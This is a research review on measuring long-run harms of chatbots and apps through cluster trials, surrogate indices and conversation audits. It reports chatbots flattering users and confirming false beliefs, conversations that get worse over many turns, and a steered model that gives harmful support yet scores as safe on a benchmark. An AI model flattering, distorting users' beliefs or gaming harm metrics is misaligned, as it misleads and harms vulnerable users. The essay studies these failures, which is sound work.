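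The shutdown was more hypothetical than the individual offers, because it would happen only if two-thirds of a university's students signed up. In the Instagram survey, students put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the apps. Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, so Bursztyn and colleagues caution that other users may feel differently.

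The result undermines any harm measure that treats continued use as evidence of benefit. Time spent, renewed subscriptions and the payment users would require to give up a product all reflect the fear of being left out as well as enjoyment. The valuations of Facebook with and without ads have the same limitation, because each user was deciding whether to leave while others stayed. AI assistants could create similar pressure. If most applicants polish their letters with AI, a student who would rather nobody did may still feel obliged to do the same.

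### Why an ordinary trial misses these effects

A trial that randomises individuals also misses these harms, because each participant joins or leaves while everyone else carries on. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared how much people valued other social apps if they alone left TikTok and if a ban removed everyone. The other apps gained more value under the ban, and an app could even be a substitute for TikTok in one case but not the other.

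Spillovers can distort a measure of harm in the same way. Suppose an AI companion makes its users 1 point lonelier on a scale with an SD of 10. It also makes everyone at a college lonelier, users or not, because their friends go out less. This second effect is 1 point if all students have the companion, and proportionally less if only some do. Average loneliness would then be:

| Share of students with the companion | Students with it | Students without it |
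|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50 |
| 25% | 51.25 | 50.25 |
| 50% | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| 75% | 51.75 | 50.75 |
| 100% | 52 | – |

An ordinary trial gives the companion to half of the students at one college. Loneliness is 51.5 among those students and 50.5 among the rest, a gap of 1 point. Giving the companion to everyone would raise loneliness from 50 to 52, so the trial misses half of the harm. Adding more students or waiting longer would not help, because the control group is also lonelier than it would be if nobody had the companion.

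### Randomising whole groups

Researchers can measure the full 2-point difference by randomising colleges instead of students. They give the companion to everyone at some colleges and to nobody at the others, then compare the two groups (52 − 50). Studies of variety also need to randomise groups, in this case classes, because a single pupil has no variety score. A study of 40 classes has only 40 variety scores, however many stories each class writes.

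This design doesn't measure how much of the harm comes from spillovers. To measure that, researchers can randomly assign each college a share of students to receive the companion, such as 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, and then choose those students by lot. The gap between the two columns in the table gives the direct effect, and the rise down the right-hand column gives the spillover onto students without the companion. Varying the share would also reveal a curve like the one for variety, which a trial at a single share could not.

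Group designs need more people because students at one college resemble each other, just as one person's messages do. The number of people needed grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of students surveyed per college and *r* is the share of the variation in loneliness that lies between colleges. With *m* = 200 and *r* = 0.02, the factor is about 5. Detecting the full effect of 0.2 SD with 80% power would take about 390 students per group if their answers were independent. With whole colleges it takes about 1,950, or ten colleges in each group, and slightly more in practice because the formula is optimistic when there are few colleges.

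Isolating the spillover requires a far larger sample. Students without the companion differ by only half a point, or 0.05 SD, between colleges at 0% and colleges at 50%. Detecting that difference takes about 31,000 students per group, spread over nearly 160 colleges. Surveying more students at each college hardly helps, because even with an unlimited number, the study would still need about 126 colleges per group. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would reduce all of these figures, but few research teams could recruit on this scale.

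A staggered rollout is often more practical, because everyone gets the product eventually. Researchers compare colleges that have it with colleges still waiting, as in the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges. That study's estimate includes effects on students who never joined, which a deactivation experiment leaves out. Selective universities got Facebook early, a problem a company could avoid by randomizing the order of the rollout. But the comparison ends when the last college gets the product, so a six-month rollout can't reveal a harm that takes two years to develop.

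These designs work only if the groups are fairly separate. Students have friends at other colleges, and a story written in one class can influence another. For hiring, the relevant group may be a whole national job market, which leaves researchers with almost nothing to randomise. They could instead link applicants' results across employers, count how many qualified people are rejected by every employer they apply to, and check whether that number rises as more employers buy the same model.

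## Testing whether a short-run score predicts a long-run outcome

No developer could run a study across 160 colleges for every update to an assistant. Sigerson and colleagues report that large online platforms each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and most experiments end within weeks. Developers therefore need what statisticians call a *surrogate*, a quick measurement that can stand in for a slow one. For example, the share of replies that a judge flags would be a good surrogate for wellbeing three months later if updates that lowered that share reliably raised wellbeing.

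### Why a correlation across users is not enough

Suppose a company surveys its users and finds that for each extra percentage point of flagged replies, wellbeing is 0.01 SD lower three months later. Flagged replies may make people unhappy, but unhappy people may also raise subjects on which the assistant is more likely to give replies that get flagged. If the second explanation accounts for the whole correlation, an update that halves the number of flagged replies will improve the score without making anyone happier.

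Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, describe the same problem on streaming services. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so the correlation between the two overstates how much extra viewing would increase renewals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that the median time to a user's next visit was about 2.7 hours less after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. The paper uses patterns like this to choose which behaviour a recommender should encourage, though it acknowledges that they are observational. Having more free time that day could lead a user both to stay longer and to return sooner.

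Medical statisticians call a measure an *individual-level surrogate* if it is associated with the outcome across people, and a *trial-level surrogate* if a treatment's average effect on the measure predicts its average effect on the outcome (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026, *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*). A developer deciding whether to release an update needs a trial-level surrogate, but the company's survey provides evidence only of an individual-level one.

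### Prentice's condition and the surrogate index

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition under which a surrogate can replace the outcome. For an assistant, it requires that, among people with the same score and the same starting characteristics, the outcome does not depend on which version they used. On average, this means

E[*Y* | *S*, *X*, new version] = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*, old version],

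where *Y* is the outcome, *S* is the score and *X* stands for the starting characteristics.

The condition fails if the update affects wellbeing by any route that the score doesn't capture. It can fail even when the score captures every route, because people with the same score under the old and new versions may differ in other ways. Suppose the new version produces fewer flagged replies for everyone. Someone who still gets many of them probably raises difficult subjects more often than someone who got just as many with the old version, and may be unhappier for that reason.

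One measurement will rarely satisfy the condition, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. They start from two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that has measured only short-run results. The other consists of older records, which include both short-run and long-run results but needn't come from an experiment. The researchers use the older records to fit a formula that predicts the long-run outcome from the short-run measurements. This prediction is the *surrogate index*. They then calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare the groups. In the simplest case,

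predicted effect = *b*₁ × (effect on measurement 1) + *b*₂ × (effect on measurement 2) + …,

where each *b* comes from the older records.

Besides random assignment, the method needs two assumptions. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition, applied to all the measurements together. *Comparability* means that people with the same short-run measurements and starting characteristics have the same expected outcome in the experiment as in the older records. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that has learned from honest advertisements that people who click on them often go on to buy. If it then tries a clickbait advertisement, clicks rise without an increase in sales. Including the time people spend on the website reduces the error in predicting sales, because someone tricked into clicking soon leaves.

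Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, where nine years of results were already available. In Riverside County, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. The average effect over the first six quarters was larger, at 11.7 points, but it later faded. The researchers set aside Riverside's later records and used three other sites to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments related to employment over the whole period. The index then predicted an effect of 6.1 points for Riverside. With only one quarter of data, it would have predicted 1.1 points.

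The prediction from six quarters was accurate even though comparability failed. People in Riverside had long-run employment about 1 point lower than people elsewhere with the same early records. A gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when researchers compare the treated group with the control group, which may be why this one had little effect on the prediction. But the data alone could not have justified the prediction. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to 12.4 points, and without comparability, with any effect from −7.6 to 19.4. Sigerson and colleagues warn that surrogate indices often come with narrow confidence intervals, which account for chance but not for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

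### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the worst kind of failure the *surrogate paradox*. It occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. People with fewer irregular heartbeats were less likely to die of heart disease, and the drug won approval, but later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths. In a milder failure, American regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brain, but it had no effect on how patients fared, according to Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*.

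The same thing could happen with an assistant. Suppose an update cuts flagged replies from 4% to 2%. At 0.01 SD per percentage point, the company predicts that wellbeing will rise by 0.02 SD. Suppose fewer flagged replies do have this effect, but the update also gives the assistant a warmer tone, so people talk to it on evenings when they would have called a friend, which lowers their wellbeing by 0.05 SD. Three months later, their wellbeing is 0.03 SD lower than it would have been without the update. Within each version, people with fewer flagged replies are still happier, so checking the correlation again would not reveal the problem. A direct test of the update's effect on wellbeing would need about 17,000 people per group to detect a difference this small.

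To judge how likely a paradox is, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists. In terms of an assistant, they are:

- Could the update harm people by a route that bypasses the score, as the warmer tone does?
- Could something else explain the link between the score and the outcome, such as unhappy people raising riskier subjects?
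- Could the update improve the score for one group of people while the outcome depends on the score in another group?

The last possibility is easy to overlook. Suppose 90% of users have plenty of friends and aren't harmed by flagged replies, and an update cuts the flagged share of their replies from 4% to 1%. The other 10% are isolated, and each extra percentage point of flagged replies lowers their wellbeing by 0.05 SD. For them, the update raises the flagged share from 4% to 6%. The isolated users' wellbeing therefore falls by 0.1 SD, which lowers the average across all users by 0.01 SD, even though the average flagged share falls from 4% to 1.5%. Bibaut and colleagues describe a similar case in streaming, where a change greatly increases viewing among loyal subscribers but slightly reduces it among those about to cancel.

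Hsiao and colleagues suggest asking how much the relation between surrogate and outcome would have to change before a promising treatment became harmful. In the warmer-assistant example, the company predicts a gain of 0.02 SD. That gain disappears if people using the new version are at least 0.02 SD worse off than people with the same score using the old version. A loss that small is easy to imagine, so the prediction is fragile. For more complicated relations, Hsiao and colleagues generate many relations similar to the one found in an earlier study and calculate how often the treatment would be harmful.

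*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate only as far as it helps under the least favourable assumptions that fit the data. If those assumptions allow the surrogate and the outcome to move in opposite directions in the same person, the method may not use the surrogate at all.

### Running the test on past experiments

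VanderWeele's questions call for judgement, but a company with enough past experiments can test a score more directly:

1. Collect experiments that tried similar kinds of update and followed people long enough to measure the outcome.
2. For each experiment, estimate the update's effect on the score and its effect on the outcome.
3. Plot each experiment as one point, with the effect on the score along the bottom and the effect on the outcome up the side, and fit a line (a *regression*).
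4. Use the line to predict the outcome in experiments that were left out of the fit, and compare the predictions with what happened.

Each experiment used random assignment, so unhappy users can't create the relation here as they could in the survey, except through chance differences between the groups. The slope can still mislead if past updates changed two things at once. If every update that reduced flagged replies also improved the assistant's factual accuracy, the slope would include the benefit of better accuracy, and the score would not reliably predict the long-run effect of an update that reduced only flagged replies.

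The scatter around the line matters as much as its slope. Suppose the line predicts a gain of 0.01 SD for each percentage point cut from the flagged share, but experiments typically land 0.02 SD above or below it. Allowing for twice that scatter, an update that cuts the share by 2 points should have an effect between about −0.02 and 0.06 SD, so it could still be harmful. To be fairly sure of avoiding harm, a company would need a cut of about 4 points. Statisticians call this minimum the *surrogate threshold effect*. Hughes and colleagues also recommend reporting the range of results to expect in a new trial, since a surrogate is meant to predict new trials.

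Even this range would have excluded the warmer assistant's result of −0.03 SD. If none of the past updates had changed the assistant's tone, the scatter would not reflect the effects of changing it. Sigerson and colleagues report that platform experts generally expect a surrogate to work only for the kind of experiment that produced it. For example, a surrogate developed from tests of notifications may be very misleading about changes to a ranking algorithm. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) makes the related point that an accurate prediction in one experiment does not guarantee accuracy in the next.

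Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, try to choose relevant experiments automatically. Using 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash, they predict an update's effect on day 55 from its effects during the first 20 days. For each new experiment, they fit the line only to past experiments whose early effects followed a similar course. The method needs only group averages, so a company could give outside researchers the data for such a test without sharing anyone's conversations. But updates can have similar early effects for different reasons. The method would match the warmer assistant with other updates that had halved flagged replies, including those that didn't change the tone.

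### How shared noise creates a false relation

The regression can bring back the misleading correlation across users, because both estimates in each experiment come from the same people. If the group with the new version happens to include more unhappy people, it will have more flagged replies and lower wellbeing, even if the update did nothing. In another experiment, the control group may happen to include more unhappy people, which reverses both differences. Across experiments, these chance differences make the two estimates correlated.

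Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Measure both the score and wellbeing in SD units, and let their correlation across users be −0.3. Each experiment has 10,000 people per group, so the chance difference between groups has a variance of 2/10,000 = 0.0002 on each measure. The true effects of updates on the score have a variance of 0.0001, and no update has any effect on wellbeing. The slope of the regression will then be about

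(−0.3 × 0.0002) / (0.0001 + 0.0002) = −0.2,

although the correct answer is zero. Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of −0.2 more precise. Larger experiments do help. With a million people per group, the slope shrinks to about −0.006.

A company can check for this problem with placebo experiments. It shuffles the records of who got which version, so that the update can't explain any difference between the groups, and reruns the regression. Any remaining slope comes from shared noise.

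The problem disappears if the two estimates come from different people. Researchers randomly split the people in each experiment into two halves, each including members of both groups. They use one half to estimate the effect on the score and the other to estimate the effect on wellbeing. If chance puts too many unhappy people in one group of the first half, that doesn't affect the second half, so the false relation averages out to zero.

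Splitting the data leaves noise in the score, and that noise flattens the line. Suppose updates affect wellbeing, with a true slope of −0.5. The true effects on the score have a variance of 0.0001, so their covariance with the effects on wellbeing is −0.00005. Each half has 5,000 people per group, so chance adds a variance of 0.0004 to the estimated effects on the score, and the regression gives a slope of −0.00005/(0.0001 + 0.0004) = −0.1. To recover the true slope, researchers can estimate the effect on the score in both halves and divide −0.00005 by the covariance between the two estimates. That covariance is 0.0001 on average, because the two estimates share only the true effects, so the result is −0.5. Bibaut and colleagues extend data splitting to nonlinear relations.

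Some experiments measure both the short-run surrogate and the long-run outcome, but measure the outcome too imprecisely to rely on it alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives a formula for weighting the two measurements. With the settings from one of Chou's simulations, the surrogate gets about 93% of the weight when each group has 1,000 people, but only about 21% when each has 10,000. If the study is large enough, researchers should ignore the surrogate and use only the outcome.

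### Netflix's 200 tests

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked how often a surrogate index would have led Netflix to the right decision. The tests compared 1,098 versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms with control versions. The outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days, and the index predicted it from the same measure during the first 14 days.

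The index and the 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions that would have launched based on the index, 79% were significantly better after 63 days (the *precision*). Of the versions that were significantly better after 63 days, 65% would have launched based on the index (the *recall*). No version that was significantly worse would have launched.

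The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, and predicting no difference for every version would have matched all of those. The 95% figure may also be slightly too high. The index found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, compared with 79% for the 63-day results, so the two methods must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases.

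Some of the agreement is also built in, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. If a version raised viewing by 1 unit a day for two weeks and then lowered it by 0.2 units a day for seven weeks, its 63-day average would still show an increase. A stricter test would compare the first 14 days with, say, the last 14.

Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the improvements is acceptable because two-week tests would let Netflix run up to four times as many experiments, and about 53% more would make up for the misses. This argument doesn't apply to harm, because a company can test another idea after missing a good one, but a harmful update that it fails to detect stays in the product.

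### When early and late effects point in opposite directions

Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that an effect rarely changes sign over time. The experts also suspected that published accounts exaggerate how common reversals are, because a reversal makes a better story. Microsoft researchers said in 2012 that they could not find a single experiment in which a significant result in one direction had become significant in the other.

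They named three areas where reversals are more common: content quality, aggressive monetisation in games, and pricing. Aggressive monetisation raises revenue until players leave. A short pricing test can miss part of the effect. For instance, a lower price may fill a holiday flat sooner, so the test records extra bookings, even though the flat would later have been booked at full price.

The clearest public examples concern quality. Sigerson and colleagues describe four. Two of these also appear in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on an earlier workshop.

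| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the control group |
| Facebook removed some quality checks, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users | After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts | After two years, they were less active |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | By three months, watch time had recovered and risen above the control group's |
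| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | People put more effort into rewording their searches | People came back less often |

In each case, the early result reflects how people respond to what they see, and the later one what they have learned about the product. People click on clickbait until they tire of it. A team relying on Facebook's month-long result would have removed the quality checks for everyone.

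Bing's experiment also served as a *positive control*, a case known to be harmful that researchers use to check whether a measure detects harm. If a team had treated more searching as a sign of interest, its measure would have failed this check, because the score would have risen as the search results got worse.

### From retention to wellbeing

The experts' experience is good evidence that two weeks of data usually predict the direction of a business result. It is much weaker evidence about harm, mainly because the outcomes they saw were retention, revenue and use. In the cases from Facebook, YouTube and Bing, waiting longer exposed the problem because dissatisfied people could leave. Someone whose companion has displaced their friends may be less likely to leave, in which case a longer retention test would not reveal the harm.

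Reversals also seem most common when the change is to content quality, the area closest to the harms at issue. Changing how flattering, warm or accurate an assistant is resembles that kind of change more than it resembles adding a button or altering a layout. A low rate of reversals across all experiments is therefore weak evidence that they are rare for such updates. Even the overall rate is uncertain because, as Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge, systematic public evidence is scarce.

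Companies also have few suitable experiments for the regression. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom affect wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. Companies tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, which protects users but leaves few harmful updates with long follow-up. A score could therefore have a good record of predicting improvements but almost no record of predicting damage. A permanent update also keeps affecting people after the early measurement. If the assistant displaces a little more human contact each month, a score from the second week misses part of the effect.

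A surrogate that has passed every test can still fail once a team tries to improve its score. One workshop participant described a platform where activity on day 7 had always predicted activity on day 60. A team that learns this can send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before, because past experiments never raised the surrogate this way. A team with a target for flagged replies could likewise meet it by making the assistant change the subject whenever someone mentions being lonely. The risk is greater when developers train the model itself on the score.

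The best early warning of loneliness may be an early measure of loneliness. The workshop's experts struggled to find a better predictor of a long-run outcome than the same outcome measured early, so a developer could ask people how lonely they are after two weeks instead of counting flagged replies. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, this would have worked for loneliness but not for feelings of competence, which showed a clear difference only at the follow-up.

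The trials of warm and flattering chatbots supply two points for the plot this test requires. In both, users' immediate ratings rose without any clear later gain in wellbeing or social satisfaction. Two trials are too few to estimate a slope, but they suggest that users' ratings are a poor surrogate for long-run outcomes when an update changes an assistant's manner. It is unclear whether a harm score would do better. Researchers who still have the conversations from these trials could score them for harm, and each further trial with a long follow-up would add another point.

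## Scoring whole conversations and simulating users

Following people for months is expensive, so some researchers try to learn more from the text of conversations. They score whole conversations instead of single replies, or have a language model play the user and talk to the chatbot for many turns or sessions. Both methods reveal things that a judge of single replies would miss, but little evidence links their scores to people's lives.

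### Disempowerment potential in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgments are not their own, or their actions go against their values. They looked for three kinds of *disempowerment potential*:

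- *Reality distortion potential*: the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against them.
- *Value judgment distortion potential*: the user lets the chatbot decide moral questions, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by having the chatbot write a break-up message.

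To protect privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. One model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical exchanges, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of harm.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Personal topics carried the most risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

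Claude seldom made up falsehoods in these conversations. More often, it agreed with something the user already suspected, and the user built on that agreement and asked for more. The distortion usually grew as the conversation went on, so the first reply could look much better than the later ones.

Severe cases are so rare that small grading errors could distort their measured rate. If the grading model wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 1,300 as severe, false alarms alone would produce a rate of 0.076%. More than 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's grade, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

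### Potential and harm

The researchers measured the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next. They compare the chatbot to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Whether that power does harm depends on how the doctor uses it. Similarly, a break-up message written by Claude may be harmless if it says exactly what the sender meant.

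Sometimes users did report what happened. 0.048% of conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted that they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never report it.

The researchers also saw each conversation without the user's other conversations. If someone asks Claude once a day what to do, in a new chat each time, every chat might get a grade of "mild", even though the person hands over hundreds of decisions in a year.

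Separate transcripts also don't show how the risk is spread across users. With one conversation per user per day, about 24% of users would encounter severe reality distortion potential at least once in a year if it occurred at random, but only 0.076% would if it affected the same people every day.

### Higher approval for riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

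Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their values. This is probably because people can regret a message they sent, but don't notice that a belief is false while they still hold it. A company that relied on ratings would therefore be warned about some harms but encouraged to continue with others.

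The ratings don't prove that people prefer disempowering replies. Only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. However, the result is consistent with the three-week randomised trial, in which flattery received higher ratings.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This could reflect a change in Claude, in who left ratings, or in how willing those people were to discuss personal problems. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

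### Scoring every turn

In an audit with simulated users, researchers can choose who the user is, which they can't do when they study real conversations. They can also repeat the conversation with several chatbots.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit called SIM-VAIL. One language model plays a user with a psychological vulnerability, such as depression or psychosis, and an aim, such as getting a belief confirmed. Five vulnerabilities and six aims give 30 profiles. Each profile had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored every reply for concerning behaviour, from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

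The scores rose as the conversations went on, and rose fastest when the simulated user had psychosis or mania. Some conversations stayed safe, some got worse gradually, some got worse early and stayed that way, and some recovered. Testing only the opening reply could not distinguish conversations that stay safe from those that get worse gradually.

The researchers also took conversations in which a reply had scored 7 or more, replaced the first such reply with a safer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies over the next five turns scored about 0.4 points lower than in the originals. A bad reply therefore makes later replies worse, and a test of isolated replies misses this effect.

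Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with simulated users who weren't trying to cause trouble. Their benchmark, AnthroBench, looks for 14 humanlike behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings, in five-turn conversations. For most of the behaviours, more than half of first appearances came after the opening reply. That alone doesn't show that the behaviours build up, because a behaviour with a constant 10% chance of appearing in each of the five replies would also make about 76% of its first appearances after the opening one. A reply with one humanlike behaviour also made others more likely in the next turn, which is better evidence of a build-up.

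SIM-VAIL instructed its simulated users to provoke failures, so its scores don't show how often real conversations go wrong. Some of the rise may have come from users pushing harder as the conversation continued. The model that scored each turn saw only the latest message and reply, so it couldn't catch a reply that was harmful only because it repeated earlier ones. A separate judge read whole conversations, and its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average of the turn scores.

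### Agreement with clinicians

To check SIM-VAIL's scores, 27 doctors rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the automated scores, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. The automated judge is about as reliable as one more doctor, but the doctors didn't agree much with each other.

Several recent audits use a similar standard. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) treats expert clinicians' judgment as the reference for a valid score. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), experts said whether they agreed with the definitions in the scoring guide. The clinicians who checked *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an audit of chatbots' conversations with adolescents, had difficulty agreeing on how to balance different approaches to safety. Clinicians' views are a reasonable guide to which replies are dangerous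 in an emergency, but they are weaker evidence about slow effects, which few clinicians have had the chance to observe.

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) proposes a way to connect conversation scores with what happens to people. Evaluators would report when risk first appears in a conversation and how it develops. They would also check short tests against much longer ones, because harmful conversations often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. In a 40-turn test by OpenAI, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable answers as conversations grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

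Morrin also argues that analysing text is never enough, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. Researchers should therefore ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how strongly they want to continue. They should then track people's sleep and behaviour. With consent, they could also link donated transcripts to health records.

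### Simulating months of use

Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, simulated 60 separate sessions per user rather than a single conversation, with an assistant that remembered earlier sessions. They based the simulated users on chat histories that 22 people had donated, and varied each user's tone and knowledge of health to produce 1,584 versions. In most simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety.

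After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice came too early, versus 2.3% in comparable calm stretches of the same simulations. For example, it urged long-term plans on someone who still needed immediate help. The same advice could be right a month later, so a judge who sees only the reply can't detect this mistake.

A judge can also miss what the assistant leaves out. Only 1.8% of sessions contained something the clinicians' guide listed as unproductive. But 67% of anxiety sessions lacked support that the clinicians expected, even when the user had brought the crisis up again. The assistant most often failed to follow up or to help plan next steps.

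Mitchell and colleagues warn that long simulations can drift into implausible stories, because the number of ways a person's life could go multiplies with every session. If each session has a 2% chance of introducing an event that makes no sense for that person, about 70% of 60-session simulations will contain at least one. In a blind test by Min and colleagues, reviewers found 87.9% of simulated messages faithful to the user's profile, almost the same as for real messages (88.0%). But the reviewers judged individual messages, not whether 60 sessions added up to a believable life.

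Mitchell and colleagues also warn of stereotyping. A model that plays an elderly person may rely on clichés about old age. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) simulated 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes, and found that chatbots tended to do worse with elderly users. Real elderly users may also get worse replies, or the result may come from how a language model portrays them.

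Simulated users also can't reveal harms that are absent from the model's training data. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues based their scenarios on 18 documented cases in which a chatbot seemed to contribute to serious harm, such as a suicide or a psychotic episode. This ties the simulation to real events but steers the search towards harms that are already known. If daily use of assistants were slowly changing how people make friends in a way nobody had described, a simulated user would be unlikely to show it.

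The researchers also largely decided in advance how the simulated users would fare. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues wrote messages in which users got worse in stages. Min and colleagues chose recovery paths at random, with a 50% chance of steady recovery each time the user returned to the crisis. Such simulations can test how a chatbot responds to someone who is getting worse, but not whether the chatbot made them worse. In the scenarios based on real cases, a language model predicted that 37% of the replies it assessed would make the situation worse, but it read those replies without the earlier conversation.

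### A positive-control test

Researchers can use an existing long study to test a conversation score against real outcomes. They take several chatbot versions whose effects on people are known from a randomised trial, score each version, and check whether the scores rank them correctly. The versions known to be worse serve as positive controls, as Bing's deliberately bad search results did.

The trial of chatbots with adjustable warmth is a good candidate because it compared five levels of warmth, and users became most attached at a moderate level. Suppose a company wants a score to use as a warning sign of attachment. The numbers below are invented, but attachment follows roughly the same curve as in the trial.

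| Version | Attachment after a month (0–100) | Conversations flagged by Score A | Conversations flagged by Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest | 20 | 4% | 1% |
| Cool | 22 | 5% | 3% |
| Neutral | 25 | 8% | 9% |
| Warm | 30 | 14% | 18% |
| Warmest | 27 | 11% | 31% |

Score A passes because it puts all five versions in the right order. Score B, which counts affectionate phrases, fails because it reverses the two versions whose users are most attached, even though its ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with the correct one. A company that relied on Score B would replace the warmest version with the warm one and make its users more attached.

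A correct ranking is more convincing when there are more versions to rank. A score that ranked versions at random would put two in the right order half the time, but five only once in 120 attempts. The trial also has to be large enough to establish the true order, and the developers should not have adjusted the score to fit that trial.

The test should include versions that turned out equally harmless or equally harmful. The warmth trial found no clear difference in loneliness between warm and cold versions, so a score meant to predict loneliness over four weeks should not flag the warm ones much more often than the cold ones.

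Ideally, researchers would apply the score to both the trial's transcripts and simulated conversations with the same versions. If it ranked the versions correctly only on the real transcripts, the problem would probably be the simulated users. Even if the score passed, the test would cover only one kind of harm. To test a score for loss of skill, researchers could use the two chatbots from the Turkish mathematics trial, one of which lowered exam scores.

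### How close published scores have come

No published score for chatbot harm appears to have been tested this way with a lasting harm as the outcome. Some researchers have used chatbots designed to behave badly, but without measuring any effect on people. Weilnhammer and colleagues told a model to write replies with very high or very low risk, and their judge nearly always distinguished the two.

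Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, altered three models to give harmful emotional support. In 20-turn conversations, one model's average safety score fell from 4.1 to 2.3 out of 5. On a standard benchmark of dangerous requests, the same model's share of unsafe answers fell from 5.4% to 0.2%, so the harmful version scored as safer. The benchmark clearly failed as a measure of emotional harm. The result is weaker evidence that the conversation score is valid, because a language model assigned that score too, and the researchers say it may need further validation against human outcomes.

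AnthroBench came closer to passing. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 people talk to either a very humanlike chatbot or a much less humanlike one, and people's perceptions matched the benchmark's ranking. But the study compared only two versions, and seeing a chatbot as humanlike isn't a harm in itself.

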